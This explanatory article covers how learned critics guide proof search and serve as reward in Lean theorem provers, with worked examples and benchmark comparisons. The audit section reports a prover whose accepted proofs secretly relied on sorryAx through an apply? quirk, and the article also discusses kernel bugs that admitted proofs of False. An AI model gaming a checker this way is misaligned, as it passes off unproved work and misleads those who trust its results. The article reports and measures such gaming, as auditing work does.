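# Learned critics in formal theorem proving: ranking proof search versus rewarding the prover

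## Proof search, learned critics and the proof checker

Formal theorem proving is the writing of mathematical proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. Language models now do much of this writing, proposing single steps or whole proofs that a program called a proof assistant then checks. Many of these systems also contain a learned critic, a model that scores unfinished or unchecked proofs for how promising or sound they look. Developers have used these scores to decide which partial proofs a search explores first, and as a reward for training the model that writes the proofs. Every critic makes mistakes, and the effects of those mistakes depend heavily on how the critic is used.

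### A proof in three commands

Lean is a proof assistant and programming language based on dependent type theory. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that in this formal system, a statement is a type and a proof is a term of that type. The kernel, a small trusted part of Lean, checks a proof mechanically by checking that the term has the stated type. Lean also includes a lot of other software that helps people build proofs. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) points out that this software doesn't need to be trustworthy, because the kernel rejects an invalid proof whatever produced it.

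People seldom write proof terms directly. They write tactics, commands that transform the current proof state, which consists of the goals still to be proved and the assumptions available for each. A short example, from Lovett Software's *Or, and the left and right tactics*, is the theorem that Q implies "P or Q":

```
example (P Q : Prop) : Q → P ∨ Q := by
  intro q     -- q : Q ⊢ P ∨ Q
  right       -- q : Q ⊢ Q
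  exact q     -- no goals
```

The notes after the dashes show the proof state after each tactic, with assumptions before the ⊢ sign and the goal after it. The first tactic assumes Q and names the assumption q. Proving either half of "P or Q" is enough to prove the whole, and `right` selects the right-hand half. The goal is now Q, which q proves. Once no goals remain, the kernel checks the term that the three tactics have built.

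If `left` replaces `right`, Lean accepts the command, since it is legal on any "or" goal, and the new goal is P. But the only assumption is Q, which is unrelated to P, so no sequence of tactics can finish the proof. Lean's response doesn't indicate this. Lean would even accept further tactics such as `exfalso`, which would replace the goal P with False, also unprovable here. Lean's official tutorial has a less obvious case, in which the tactic `generalize` turns 2 + 3 = 5, provable in one step, into 2 + x = 5 for an arbitrary x, which is unprovable.

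### What a critic adds

The model that proposes tactics or whole proofs is the policy. The search can still find a three-line proof when the policy makes poor suggestions, because there are few alternatives to try, but a long proof has far more. *HunyuanProver* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a Lean prover built at Tencent whose policy samples eight tactics at each step of the search, with a limit of 800 steps. If all eight always run and lead to new states, 585 steps are enough to try every sequence of four tactics, and trying every sequence of five would take another 4,096 steps. A proof of twenty tactics is one of about 10^18 sequences.

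Lean gives a little feedback during the search, since an illegal tactic fails immediately, but it doesn't rank the legal ones. It can confirm that a branch succeeds only when the proof is finished. Until then, it doesn't distinguish a branch one tactic short of a proof from one that can never succeed.

A critic fills this gap with a score for every intermediate state. What the score is meant to predict varies. One of the critics in HunyuanProver estimates the chance of success, which for a policy π and a proof state s is

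$$V^{\pi}(s) = \Pr(\pi \text{ completes the proof, starting from } s).$$

Learned critics are also called value functions or evaluators. One kind estimates how many steps remain in a proof. Another reads a whole proof and estimates whether it is valid, and its score is used in place of the proof checker's result.

Critic error is the gap between the critic's score and the quantity it is meant to predict. The π in the formula matters because the chance of success depends on both the state and the policy. A provable state may still deserve a score near zero if the proof needs an idea that this policy almost never produces.

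Some critics have no such clear target. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, prompt a language model to rate a proposed proof step from 0 to 100 for usefulness, and average five ratings. They want a more graded signal than the compiler's yes or no, so that a good intermediate step can earn credit before any complete proof compiles. A rating of 70 does not clearly correspond to the probability of any particular event, so the critic's accuracy has to be judged mainly by how well the search performs with it.

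### Ordering the search or rewarding the prover

In a search, the critic's scores determine which proof state the prover expands next, and the kernel checks whether the resulting proof is valid. The simplest method is best-first search, which always expands the highest-scoring state on the frontier, the set of states generated but not yet expanded. When the critic supplies reward, its score is used in a training update, typically a policy gradient, that changes the prover's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

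Suppose a critic gives 0.9 to the state after `left` in the example above, which is a dead end, and 0.2 to the state after `right`, which is provable. Best-first search expands the dead end first and returns to the provable state once everything in the bad branch scores below 0.2. One more step then finishes the proof. If the bad branch keeps producing states that score above 0.2, the search may run out of budget and leave the theorem unproved. Overrating a dead end wastes steps, but underrating a provable state is more serious because it can prevent the search from finding the proof, though only when no other route to it scores better. Neither error can make a false theorem pass, and neither changes the prover, which starts a new search on the next theorem.

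When the same scores serve as the reward, the update makes `left` more likely in states of this kind. The prover will then propose `left` more often on later theorems, including ones that the critic would have scored correctly. Underrating `right` is harder to notice, because the policy proposes it less and training then contains fewer examples that could reveal the mistake. If the critic scores whole proofs, overrating means accepting an invalid proof, and training then teaches the prover to write more like it. A kernel check at the end would still stop those proofs from counting as theorems, but the tendency to write them would remain in the prover's weights even after the critic is removed.

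Vamshi and Yang measured how much critic quality matters in search alone. They used Goedel-Prover-V2-8B both to write proofs and to propose steps, and changed only the critic. With 32 proof attempts per problem on MiniF2F, a set of 244 competition problems, the solve rate was 82.7% with the weakest of three critics, 84.2% with the middle one and 86.1% with the best. The gap between the weakest and the best is about eight problems. No accepted proof from this prover failed their later audit, so a worse critic reduced the number of theorems proved without letting in false ones. A critic can also be too weak to improve on independent attempts. When only the critic's scores guided the search, the same prover solved 81.6% in one variant and 82.7% in another, against 82.4% for 32 independent attempts without search. The 84.2% result came from adding a second signal, the share of proof attempts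 that compiled.

Some systems mix the two uses. In expert iteration, the policy learns to imitate proofs found by search, and the updated policy is then used in a new search. The update doesn't use the critic's scores, but those scores influence which theorems the search proves and which proofs it finds for the policy to learn from.

The harm a critic does also depends on optimization pressure, meaning how far a procedure shifts what the prover examines or produces toward high critic scores. If a critic is right about nearly every candidate, but one in a thousand is a dead end that it scores above all the rest, a candidate picked at random will be one of these dead ends 0.1% of the time. The highest-scoring of ten candidates will be one 1% of the time, and the highest-scoring of a thousand will be one 63% of the time. Harder selection thus makes the same critic's rare mistake the usual outcome.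 Training can push further than a single selection because each update shifts the distribution from which the next candidates come.

### What the kernel's acceptance covers

The argument so far has relied on the fact that a critic's errors cannot make the kernel accept an invalid proof. That holds for the kernel, but "the proof compiled" is a weaker claim than "this theorem has a proof". The Lean reference manual describes a series of increasingly strict checks and calls for the stricter ones when a proof is potentially malicious, a category that includes AI-generated proofs nobody has reviewed.

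The blue double check mark in the Lean editor gives the weakest level of assurance. It means that the kernel has accepted a proof of the statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Lean also lets a user write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and fills the gap with the axiom `sorryAx`, from which anything can be proved. If an earlier lemma contains a `sorry`, a theorem that uses the lemma still gets its check mark. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through other theorems. Three axioms are standard and harmless, but if `sorryAx` appears in the list, a proof is missing somewhere.

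The next check is replay, in which the tool lean4checker reads the stored proofs and runs them through the kernel again. This is useful because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it, and such a program can add a theorem to the record without sending it through the kernel. The strictest check, a tool named comparator, also guards against a file that changes what the statement means. The user writes the original statement in a separate trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it outside the sandbox, and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file. No tool can check whether the trusted file states the mathematics its author intended.

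Even the kernel has had flaws. The Lean (2026) notes for version 4.32.2, of 28 July, describe a bug that let a malicious program get a proof of False accepted, even with comparator in use. Version 4.34.0, released on 14 September, fixed three more bugs that allowed proofs of False, all found by internal models at OpenAI, according to its Lean (2026) release notes. Those three require deliberately constructed input and do not threaten ordinary work, but they matter for anyone who checks proofs from an untrusted source, which arguably includes a prover under strong optimization pressure. A second kernel written by different programmers gives some protection. According to its page on Reservoir, comparator can now run one, nanoda, alongside Lean's own, but nanoda also accepted the bogus proof from one of the September bugs.

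### An audit of accepted proofs

Vamshi and Yang's system uses Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses branches by their average estimated value plus a bonus for rarely visited ones. A branch's value comes from the critic's rating and the share of complete Lean proofs along that branch that pass the checking pipeline. A proof passed if it compiled and a scan found no `sorry`. Vamshi and Yang then ran `#print axioms` on every accepted proof, from three provers on four benchmarks.

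One combination failed. On PutnamBench, a set of 659 university competition problems, many accepted proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B depended on `sorryAx`.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Accepted | Removed by audit | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Independent sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

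The proofs exploited a quirk of the tactic `apply?`, which under certain conditions closes a goal it has not proved and leaves no visible `sorry`. One of them, about towers of powers of two, looks like an ordinary induction, but its inductive step tries several legitimate tactics and then falls back on `apply?`. Without that fallback, the proof does not compile. The kernel was right to accept the term, which was a correct proof from axioms that included `sorryAx`, but the pipeline did not check the axioms.

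Search produced more false successes than sampling did, 19 against 8 at 128 attempts. Vamshi and Yang do not blame the search for this, and the proportions support them. The audit removed 43% of the accepted search proofs and 44% of the sampled ones, so search seems to have increased genuine and false proofs by about the same factor. At 32 attempts the shares were 41% and 31%, but the counts were far too small to establish a difference. Search could still plausibly have encouraged exploits, because a false proof that compiled raised the value of its branch just as much as a genuine one. Omitting the audit is most misleading when measuring the benefit of extra attempts. Going from 32 to 128 independent samples appeared to gain five theorems, but the gain after the audit was one.

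None of the other two provers' accepted proofs depended on `sorryAx` on any benchmark, so search alone does not create the trick; the prover must already have learned it. DeepSeek's developers had documented the behaviour with an older version of Lean. They had also trained the model by reinforcement learning on the proof assistant's verdicts, which may be how it learned the trick, although Vamshi and Yang do not trace its origin.

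## Best-first search ordered by a critic: InternLM2.5-StepProver and HunyuanProver

Best-first search starts with the theorem as the only state on the frontier and then repeats a short cycle:

1. Take the highest-scoring state off the frontier.
2. Let the policy sample K tactics for it.
3. Run each tactic in Lean. A tactic that fails leads nowhere. A tactic that leaves no goals completes the proof, and the search stops. Any other tactic produces a new proof state.
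4. Throw away new states that repeat earlier ones, score the others with the critic and add them to the frontier.
5. Go back to step 1, unless the budget has run out or the frontier is empty.

For HunyuanProver, Li and colleagues write the choice in step 1 as

$$\hat n = \arg\max_{n \in \mathcal N} \mathrm{Critic}(n),$$

where 𝒩 is the frontier. Each state gets only one expansion. If all eight tactics that HunyuanProver samples for a provable state are wrong, the search doesn't come back to try others. Provers therefore repeat the whole search, often hundreds of times with fresh random tactics, and count a theorem as proved if any run succeeds. Each run is a pass, and the usual measure of budget is passes × tactics per expansion × expansions per pass.

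The search can also run without a trained critic, because the policy already assigns a probability to every tactic it proposes. Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, score a state s_L that lies L tactics from the theorem by

$$\mathrm{score}(s_L) = \frac{\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \log p(a_t \mid s_t)}{L^{\alpha}},$$

where a_t is the tactic applied in state s_t. With α = 0 this is a plain sum, and every further tactic lowers it. Suppose the policy gave probability 0.5 to each of the eight tactics on a path. The state at the end scores 8 × ln 0.5 = −5.5, so the search will first open a state that is one tactic from the theorem, even if the policy gave that tactic a probability of only 0.01 (a score of −4.6). With α = 1 the score is an average. The deep state then scores −0.69 and goes first.

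### The critic in InternLM2.5-StepProver

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a critic in *InternLM2.5-StepProver* because their searches by log-probability rarely produced deep proofs. The critic assigns each proof state s a number, V(s). It is trained on pairs of states, taken from proofs that earlier searches had found, where one state should score higher than the other. In a path pair, both states are on the same successful path, and the later one should score higher. A sibling pair contains a state on the path and another child of the same parent that did not lead to a proof, and the state on the path should score higher. In the "P or Q" example, a sibling pair would rank the state after `right` above the state after `left`.

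The training resembles that of the reward models used to tune chatbots, for which the standard loss on a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(V(s^{+}) - V(s^{-})\big),$$

where s⁺ is the preferred state and σ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the two scores enters the loss.

These labels require no extra computation beyond the search itself, but some of them will be wrong. A sibling counts as worse whenever the search failed to finish a proof from it, even if a short proof exists. When a successful path contains useless steps, the critic learns from the path pairs that those steps are progress. Wu and colleagues found many irrelevant steps in some of their proofs and kept searching for shorter proofs. The pairs also omit states further down a dead branch, because a sibling is only one step away from a successful path. The critic has to extrapolate to these states, which are common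 in a search that has taken a wrong turn.

Wu and colleagues measured the critic's effect by keeping the policy and the budget fixed, with 32 tactics per expansion and 600 expansions per pass. One set of runs used average log-probability for all passes, while the other used it for half of the passes and the critic for the other half. The table gives the share of MiniF2F test problems that each set solved.

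| Passes | Log-probability only | Half of the passes ordered by the critic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.6% | 58.5% |
| 16 | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| 64 | 59.2% | 63.8% |
| 256 | 59.4% | 65.9% |

At 256 passes, the runs that gave half their budget to the critic proved about 16 more of the 244 theorems than the runs ordered by log-probability alone. Wu and colleagues give no result for the critic alone, so part of the gain may come from using two different orderings, each of which finds some proofs that the other misses. This is plausible because going from 64 to 256 passes with log-probability alone added only 0.2 points, so the mixed runs lost very little by using half of their passes for a different ordering. The results with small budgets don't settle the question, since at four passes the mixed runs were 5.9 points ahead on the test problems but only 0.1 ahead on the validation problems.

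The proofs from critic-guided search were longer, at 4.44 steps on average against 1.66. Each average covers only the problems that method solved, so the difference could mean that critic-guided search proved harder theorems or that it found longer proofs of easy ones. Li and colleagues saw both effects with HunyuanProver, whose trained critic led to more deep proofs but also longer proofs of some of the easiest theorems.

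Wu and colleagues also used their critic to decide which problems to keep working on. They proved or disproved 14,075 of the about 82,000 competition-style statements in their training corpus. Those took 331 CPU days, while the unsolved statements took 21,033, or 98.5% of the total. To reduce the time spent on statements they were unlikely to solve, they scored every unproved statement with the critic and continued searching only on the top half.

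An error does more damage here than in the queue. A low score in the queue delays a state, but a statement in the lower half gets no further search and contributes no proof to the policy's training. The scores also deserve less trust here. Every training pair comes from the search for a single theorem, so adding 10 to all the critic's scores for one theorem would not change the loss. The critic is therefore never directly trained to compare theorems. It may still learn to, since easy goals share features, but Wu and colleagues report no comparison with a randomly chosen half. They also say that they had no stable metric for a critic's quality, which made it hard to improve.

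### HunyuanProver's three critics

Li and colleagues designed three critics for HunyuanProver. The simplest, policy confidence, is the average log-probability of the tokens in a tactic and needs no training.

The process reward model is the critic that estimates the chance of success. Li and colleagues labelled each state in earlier search trees +1 if it led to a proof and −1 if it did not, then trained the model to minimize the squared error on these labels. If a proportion p of similar states are labelled +1, the best prediction for them is 2p − 1, which is the success probability rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

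The distance critic predicts how many steps remain. An exact count is hard to predict for a complicated state, so the model narrows the number down in stages. On a scale from 1 to 8, the number 6 becomes (2, 3, 6), meaning the second half of the range, the third quarter and the sixth number. The critic does the same for numbers up to 64. The search compares two states by comparing these lists directly, so the coarse predictions, which are easier to get right, take priority over the fine ones.

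Li and colleagues tried the distance critic with two versions of their policy. On version 14, replacing policy confidence with the distance critic raised the MiniF2F result from 62.70% to 65.57%. On version 16, the result rose from 64.75% to 68.44% (158 to 167 theorems) on the same budget of 600 passes, with eight tactics per expansion and 400 expansions per pass. These are single results without error bars, but the gain is similar in both versions. Li and colleagues combined the process reward model only with Monte Carlo tree search, so its value in best-first search is unknown.

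They also warn that only the critic's score guides best-first search, so any bias or misjudgment in that score can harm the search.

### How a bad branch captures the search

Even when a critic has no overall bias, the states that best-first search opens first tend to have scores that are too high. This is the selection effect. Suppose the critic's errors are independent from one state to the next and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The frontier holds 1,000 dead states whose correct score is 0, and one provable state with a score of 0.2. About 23 of the dead states will score above 0.2, the highest at around 0.32, and the search will open these before the provable state.

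Independent errors nevertheless waste few expansions. If each dead state has four children, each with the same 2.3% chance of scoring above 0.2, opening an overrated state leads on average to only 0.09 further wasted expansions among its children. The 23 overrated states therefore account for about 25 wasted expansions in total, including their own.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A child state usually has the same assumptions as its parent and a similar goal, so a feature that wrongly raised the parent's score is probably still there. If a child of an overrated dead state has more than a one in four chance of being overrated too, each such state produces more than one overrated child on average, and the chain of overrated states may never end.

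An extreme case shows how quickly the cost grows. A provable state is waiting on the frontier with a score of 0.5. Next to it is the top of a dead subtree in which every state has four children. The critic gives 0.9 to every state in this subtree down to depth 3, and 0.1 to everything below. The search opens the top state, its 4 children, the 16 states below them and the 64 below those:

$$1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85.$$

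The provable state has the highest score only after 85 wasted expansions. If the critic overrates the subtree to depth 4, the search wastes 341 expansions, and if to depth 5, it wastes 1,365. A pass of InternLM2.5-StepProver is limited to 600 expansions, so it could recover from an error that reaches depth 4 but not from one that reaches depth 5.

Some dead subtrees are infinite. The tactic `have h : True := trivial` works on any goal and adds a useless assumption, so a prover can repeat it under new names and produce a new state each time. HunyuanProver detects repeated states by comparing their text, so it would miss these states. If the critic scores every state in such a branch above 0.5, best-first search never expands the provable state, no matter how large the budget.

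None of this produces a false proof, but the theorem stays unproved. Another pass with the same critic may fail in the same way, since new tactics do not change how the critic scores similar states. Mixing in passes with a different ordering, as Wu and colleagues did, gives some protection. Monte Carlo tree search counters this problem with a bonus for rarely visited branches.

### When the size of a score matters

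Step 1 of the algorithm uses only the order of the scores. For any strictly increasing function g,

$$\arg\max_{n} g(V(n)) = \arg\max_{n} V(n),$$

so a critic that gives two states 0.501 and 0.500 has exactly the same effect as one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01. It can be badly wrong about the probability of success and still order the search perfectly. Conversely, an error of 0.002 can cost the theorem if it puts an endless dead branch ahead of the provable state. The distance critic's lists and the preference-trained scores of InternLM2.5-StepProver work for this reason, although neither is a probability.

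The scale starts to matter when a search adds the critic's score to something else. George, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LeanProgress*, fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters to predict the number of remaining steps, and combined its prediction with the policy's log-probability score P(s):

$$C(s) = \alpha N(s) + (1-\alpha) P(s), \qquad N(s) = -\frac{2\,\hat n(s)}{N_{\max}}.$$

Here n̂(s) is the predicted number of steps, N_max is the maximum number of steps, and α is the weight on the prediction. Suppose α = 0.2, state A has N = −0.5 and P = −1.0, and state B has N = −1.5 and P = −0.6. A's total is −0.90 and B's is −0.78, so the search expands B first. If the 2 in the formula were a 4, the totals would be −1.00 and −1.08, and the search would expand A first, even though the critic's ranking of the two states would be unchanged.

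George and colleagues tested this on theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, with an existing policy called ReProver.

| Weight α on predicted steps | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| 0 (log-probability only) | 41.4% |
| 0.2 | 45.2% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% |
| 1 (predicted steps only) | 18.5% |

Giving the critic a small weight raised the share of theorems proved by 3.8 points, well above the variation of about 0.7 points between runs. Using the critic alone cut the share by more than half, even though it predicted the exact number of steps for 75.8% of test states. This is probably because George and colleagues took every training state from a successful proof, so each one had a definite number of steps remaining. A dead end has no such number, but the model still predicts one, which may be small if the dead end looks simple. The test states also came from successful proofs, so the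 75.8% figure doesn't measure accuracy on dead ends. With a stronger base model, exact predictions rose to 79.4% and the share of theorems proved to 46.4%.

The scale of the critic's scores matters even more when the search discards states below a cutoff. *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover in which a prompted language model, the Critic, estimates the probability that each new state can be completed in a few more steps. The search drops any state that scores below 0.05. If the only provable state scores 0.04, VERITAS will never reach it, whereas a best-first search without a cutoff would reach it after the better-scoring states ran out. Halving every score would not change that best-first search, but it would make VERITAS drop every state that had scored between 0.05 and 0.10.

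VERITAS also adjusts how much it searches for each theorem. If five initial attempts at a whole proof fail, the Critic estimates the chance that further search will succeed, and theorems below 0.1 get two expansions instead of ten. Acharya and colleagues ran the system on the MiniF2F test problems with two general-purpose models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. With Haiku, the system solved two of the 23 theorems rated below 0.1, compared with 25 of the 35 rated higher. With Luna, it solved one of the 29 rated below 0.1, compared with 35 of the 49 rated higher. Other methods that spent their full budget on the low-rated theorems solved at most two of them, so most of these theorems were hard. But the Critic also marked some statements as false, and the system then proved one of them, which was possible only because low-rated theorems still get two expansions.

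Without the Critic, the search solved one more theorem with Haiku and five more with Luna, but it cost 41% more with Haiku and 26% more with Luna. The gain with Haiku is well within the statistical uncertainty, and the gain with Luna is borderline. The test doesn't separate the effects of dropping states and rationing theorems, but it suggests that the Critic made the search considerably cheaper but lost a few proofs.

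A search can also treat scores as odds. Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, work with whole proofs. Each node in their search tree is a failed proof with Lean's error messages, and the prover either repairs one of these or starts again. It picks a node at random with

$$\Pr(n) \propto e^{V(n)}.$$

Every node keeps some chance of being picked, so no overrated branch can block the others forever. The length of the delay depends on the size of the scoring error. Suppose an overrated branch scores Δ higher than a repairable proof, and every attempt on that branch adds another node with the same inflated score. At the t-th choice, the search picks the repairable proof with probability 1/(1 + t·e^Δ). The median wait until it does so is 5 choices when Δ is 1, about 100 when Δ is 2, and about 650,000 when Δ is 3. The largest budget in the paper is 256. With an endless supply of overrated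 nodes, best-first search would never pick the repairable proof at any of these three gaps.

Li, Tian and Wang compared their value model with choosing nodes uniformly at random. With 256 attempts per problem on PutnamBench, the value model raised the number of problems solved from 104 to 110 for a prover with 32 billion parameters and from 21 to 25 for one with 8 billion. Most of the larger prover's improvement came from learning to repair proofs, since the original model had solved 41 problems by writing each proof from scratch.

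### How much a critic adds

BFS-Prover uses no critic and orders its search by the log-probability formula above, with α = 0.5. The BFS-Prover paper argues that the system's success casts doubt on the need for value functions and Monte Carlo tree search. The table compares BFS-Prover with the critic-guided provers on the MiniF2F test set.

| Prover | Ordering | Tactics sampled per theorem, at most | Solved |
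|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | Log-probability | 4.9 million | 59.4% |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | Half log-probability, half critic | 4.9 million | 65.9% |
| HunyuanProver v16 | Policy confidence | 1.9 million | 64.8% |
| HunyuanProver v16 | Distance critic | 1.9 million | 68.4% |
| BFS-Prover | Log-probability | 2.5 million | 70.8% |

BFS-Prover has the best result, but it differs from the other two provers in its policy as well as its ordering. All three policies have about seven billion parameters, though they started from different base models and were trained on different problems. The comparison shows that a good policy without a critic can beat a weaker one with a critic, but a critic might still improve BFS-Prover. According to the paper's list of contributions, Xin and colleagues explored value functions during development, but they report no results. Wherever developers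 have held the policy fixed, in InternLM2.5-StepProver, HunyuanProver and LeanProgress, the critic has added about 3 to 6.5 points at the main budget.

BFS-Prover also gives a rough idea of how much mixing orderings helps. Combining the proofs from searches with α at 0, 0.5 and 1 raised its result from 70.8% to 72.95%. The extra searches must account for some of this increase, but the result supports the suspicion that part of InternLM2.5-StepProver's gain came from mixing orderings.

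Log-probability can also be wrong, since a policy can be confident about a dead end. The selection effect applies to that confidence as well as to a critic's score. Xin and colleagues gave their policy a final round of training on pairs of tactics from the same state, one from a successful proof and one that caused a Lean error. This raised the result at 2,048 passes from 70.38% to 70.83%. The training cannot directly correct a mistake such as `left`, which causes no Lean error and so never appears as a bad example.

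Better policy training has since achieved more than any of these critics. In *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search...*, Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) present BFS-Prover-V2, which again has no separate critic. Its training corpus grew from about 900,000 statements to 3 million. After each round of search, they dropped the tactics to which the policy gave the highest and lowest probabilities. When progress stalled, they retrained the model from its base version on cleaner proofs. The seven-billion-parameter model solved 82.4% of MiniF2F, compared with the first version's best result of 73.0%. Both figures combine many searches, and the paper doesn't give the total budget for either, so some of the difference may come from extra computation.

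The larger, 32-billion-parameter version reached 86.1%, and 95.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as a planner. The planner proposes intermediate claims for the prover to establish one at a time, but does not score states. If the prover gets stuck on a claim, the planner writes a new plan that often breaks that claim into smaller ones. An overrated branch can then waste the budget for one claim without ending the whole attempt.

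Xin and colleagues say that adding a critic to the first BFS-Prover would effectively double the number of model calls, because every expansion would need one call for the policy and one for the value. Counted this way, HunyuanProver with its critic used about 3.8 million calls per theorem, compared with BFS-Prover's 2.5 million. But a critic call can take much less time than a prover call. Li, Tian and Wang put their value model at less than 0.1% of running time, because it produces a single number while the prover writes thousands of tokens for each proof. A tactic is often shorter than 50 tokens, so the critic takes a larger share of the time in a step-by-step prover, though probably still less than half if it only returns one number.

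## Critics inside Monte Carlo tree search: HyperTree Proof Search and AlphaProof

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps an average score for each branch and updates it whenever the search scores another state further down, whereas best-first search never revises a state's score. MCTS also adds the bonus mentioned earlier for rarely visited branches.

For each tactic a at a state s, the search stores N(s, a), the number of times it has taken that tactic, and Q(s, a), the average value it has found there. It then repeats four steps:

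1. Selection. Starting from the theorem, follow the tactic with the highest selection score at each state until reaching a state that has no branches yet.
2. Expansion. Let the policy sample tactics for that state, run them in Lean and add a branch for each one that works.
3. Evaluation. Score the state with the critic.
4. Backup. Carry the score back up the path to the theorem, adding one to each N and averaging the score into each Q.

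The usual selection score is PUCT, short for "predictor upper confidence bound applied to trees":

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

P(a | s) is the prior, the probability that the policy gives to the tactic, and c is a constant that scales the bonus. The bonus grows slowly as the search visits the parent state and shrinks each time the search takes this tactic.

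### How visits correct an overrated branch

Suppose a state has two children, a dead one with a value of 0.9 and a provable one with a value of 0.5. Both have a prior of 0.5, and c is 1. We hold the values fixed to isolate the effect of the bonus. The search has visited the provable child once, and all other visits have gone to the dead child.

| Visits to the parent | Score of the dead child | Score of the provable child |
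|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| 6 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

After six visits, the provable child has the higher score and the search returns to it. If the values never change, the provable child gets about 10 of the first 100 visits and 37 of the first 1,000.

In a real search, the values do change. Low scores deeper in the dead branch lower its average, and progress in the other branch raises that branch's average.

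In *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (2018), Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues used learned values in Monte Carlo tree search before language models wrote formal proofs. Their prover, rlCoP, works in first-order logic, and its policy and critic are sets of decision trees. They trained the critic on states from earlier attempts, with a target of 0 if the attempt failed and 0.99 to the power of the number of steps left if it succeeded. Of 2,003 problems, rlCoP solved 770 without learning, 856 in its best round with only a learned value, and 1,087 in its best round with only a learned policy. With both, it solved 1,235 in the twentieth round. The critic therefore added more to a search with a learned policy (148 problems) than to one without (86).

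After every 2,000 iterations, rlCoP commits to one step and continues from there. If an overrated branch is ahead at that point, rlCoP spends the rest of the attempt inside it. Later provers avoid this risk by keeping the whole tree until the search ends.

### Tactics that create several goals

Many tactics replace one goal with several. Induction, for example, leaves a base case and an inductive step, and the proof needs both. The search chooses one tactic at each goal but must then prove every goal that the tactic creates. A path from the theorem to a single state covers only one of those goals.

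Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, designed their search around this problem. HyperTree Proof Search (HTPS) picks one tactic at each goal and then follows all the goals that the tactic creates. The selection step therefore produces a partial proof tree, and proving all of its unfinished goals would prove the theorem. The search expands each of these goals and gives it a value. A solved goal gets 1, and a goal for which every sampled tactic failed gets 0. The critic estimates the rest. In the backup step, the value of a goal g is the product of the values of the goals that its tactic t creates:

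$$v(g) = \prod_{g' \in \mathrm{children}(g,t)} v(g').$$

If a tactic creates three goals with values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the product is 0.072. Their average, 0.6, would hide the fact that the proof will probably fail on the third goal. The product is the probability of proving all three only if they succeed or fail independently, which Lample and colleagues assume for simplicity. Multiplying also compounds the critic's errors. If the critic gives 0.9 to each of four goals that deserve 0.6, the product is 0.66 instead of 0.13.

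AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, handles several goals differently. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that its critic predicts the number of tactics still needed, and that a group of goals takes the value of its hardest goal. If three goals need 5, 5 and 20 tactics, the group counts as 20 tactics away from a proof. Taking the longest branch favours tactics that split a goal into parts of similar difficulty, though the sum, 30, would be the more natural choice.

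AlphaProof's search enters one goal at a time, favoring the one the critic rates hardest. When the critic is right, this avoids wasting work on easy goals if the hard one is impossible. But if the critic rates an impossible goal as easy, the search may work on the others first. Lample and colleagues give this risk as a reason for following all the goals at once. AlphaProof limits the risk by multiplying the exploration bonus when choosing between goals, by a factor that Hubert and colleagues list as 64 in their supplementary tables.

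### What HyperTree Proof Search learns from its searches

Lample and colleagues trained the policy and the critic while the searches were running, and sent new weights to the provers every five minutes. One transformer serves as both. The critic's score is the probability that the transformer assigns to "provable" when the only options are "provable" and "unprovable".

The critic's training target is 1 for a solved goal and 0 for one where every sampled tactic failed. For an unfinished goal that the search has visited often enough, the target is the final Q of the tactic the selection rule ranks highest. These are called soft targets because they can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The alternative, hard targets, are 1 for solved goals and 0 for all others.

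Lample and colleagues compared the two on Metamath, a proof language whose only rule is substitution, and on Equations, their own environment for proving identities and inequalities. The Metamath figures are the share of theorems proved within eight attempts, and the Equations figures are the share of identities proved at least once during training.

| Critic | Metamath validation | Metamath test | Equations |
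|---|---|---|---|
| Soft targets | 68.6% | 57.4% | 78.1% |
| Hard targets | 67.6% | 57.4% | 63.1% |
| No critic (0.5 for every unfinished goal) | 64.8% | 52.2% | 65.6% |

On Equations, the critic with hard targets did worse than no critic. A search that runs out of budget leaves many provable goals unproved, and hard targets train the critic to score these as unprovable. On Metamath, hard and soft targets gave almost the same results, so the evidence for soft targets comes mainly from Equations.

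Soft targets have their own weakness because the Q of an unfinished goal is mostly an average of the critic's scores for goals further down. If the critic gives 0.9 to a group of related dead-end goals, their targets will also be close to 0.9, and training will repeat the error. Solved and failed goals add information from outside the critic, but the failures are not fully reliable because the policy may not have sampled a tactic that works.

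The choice of training data for the policy made an even larger difference.

| What the policy imitates | Metamath validation | Metamath test | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search's preferences at often-visited goals | 51.6% | 54.4% | 37.5% |
| All proofs of the theorem | 57.4% | 54.8% | 37.5% |
| Shortest proof of the theorem | 68.6% | 57.4% | 71.3% |
| All proofs of every solved goal | 61.2% | 57.2% | 40.6% |
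| Shortest proof of every solved goal | 65.0% | 58.8% | 78.1% |

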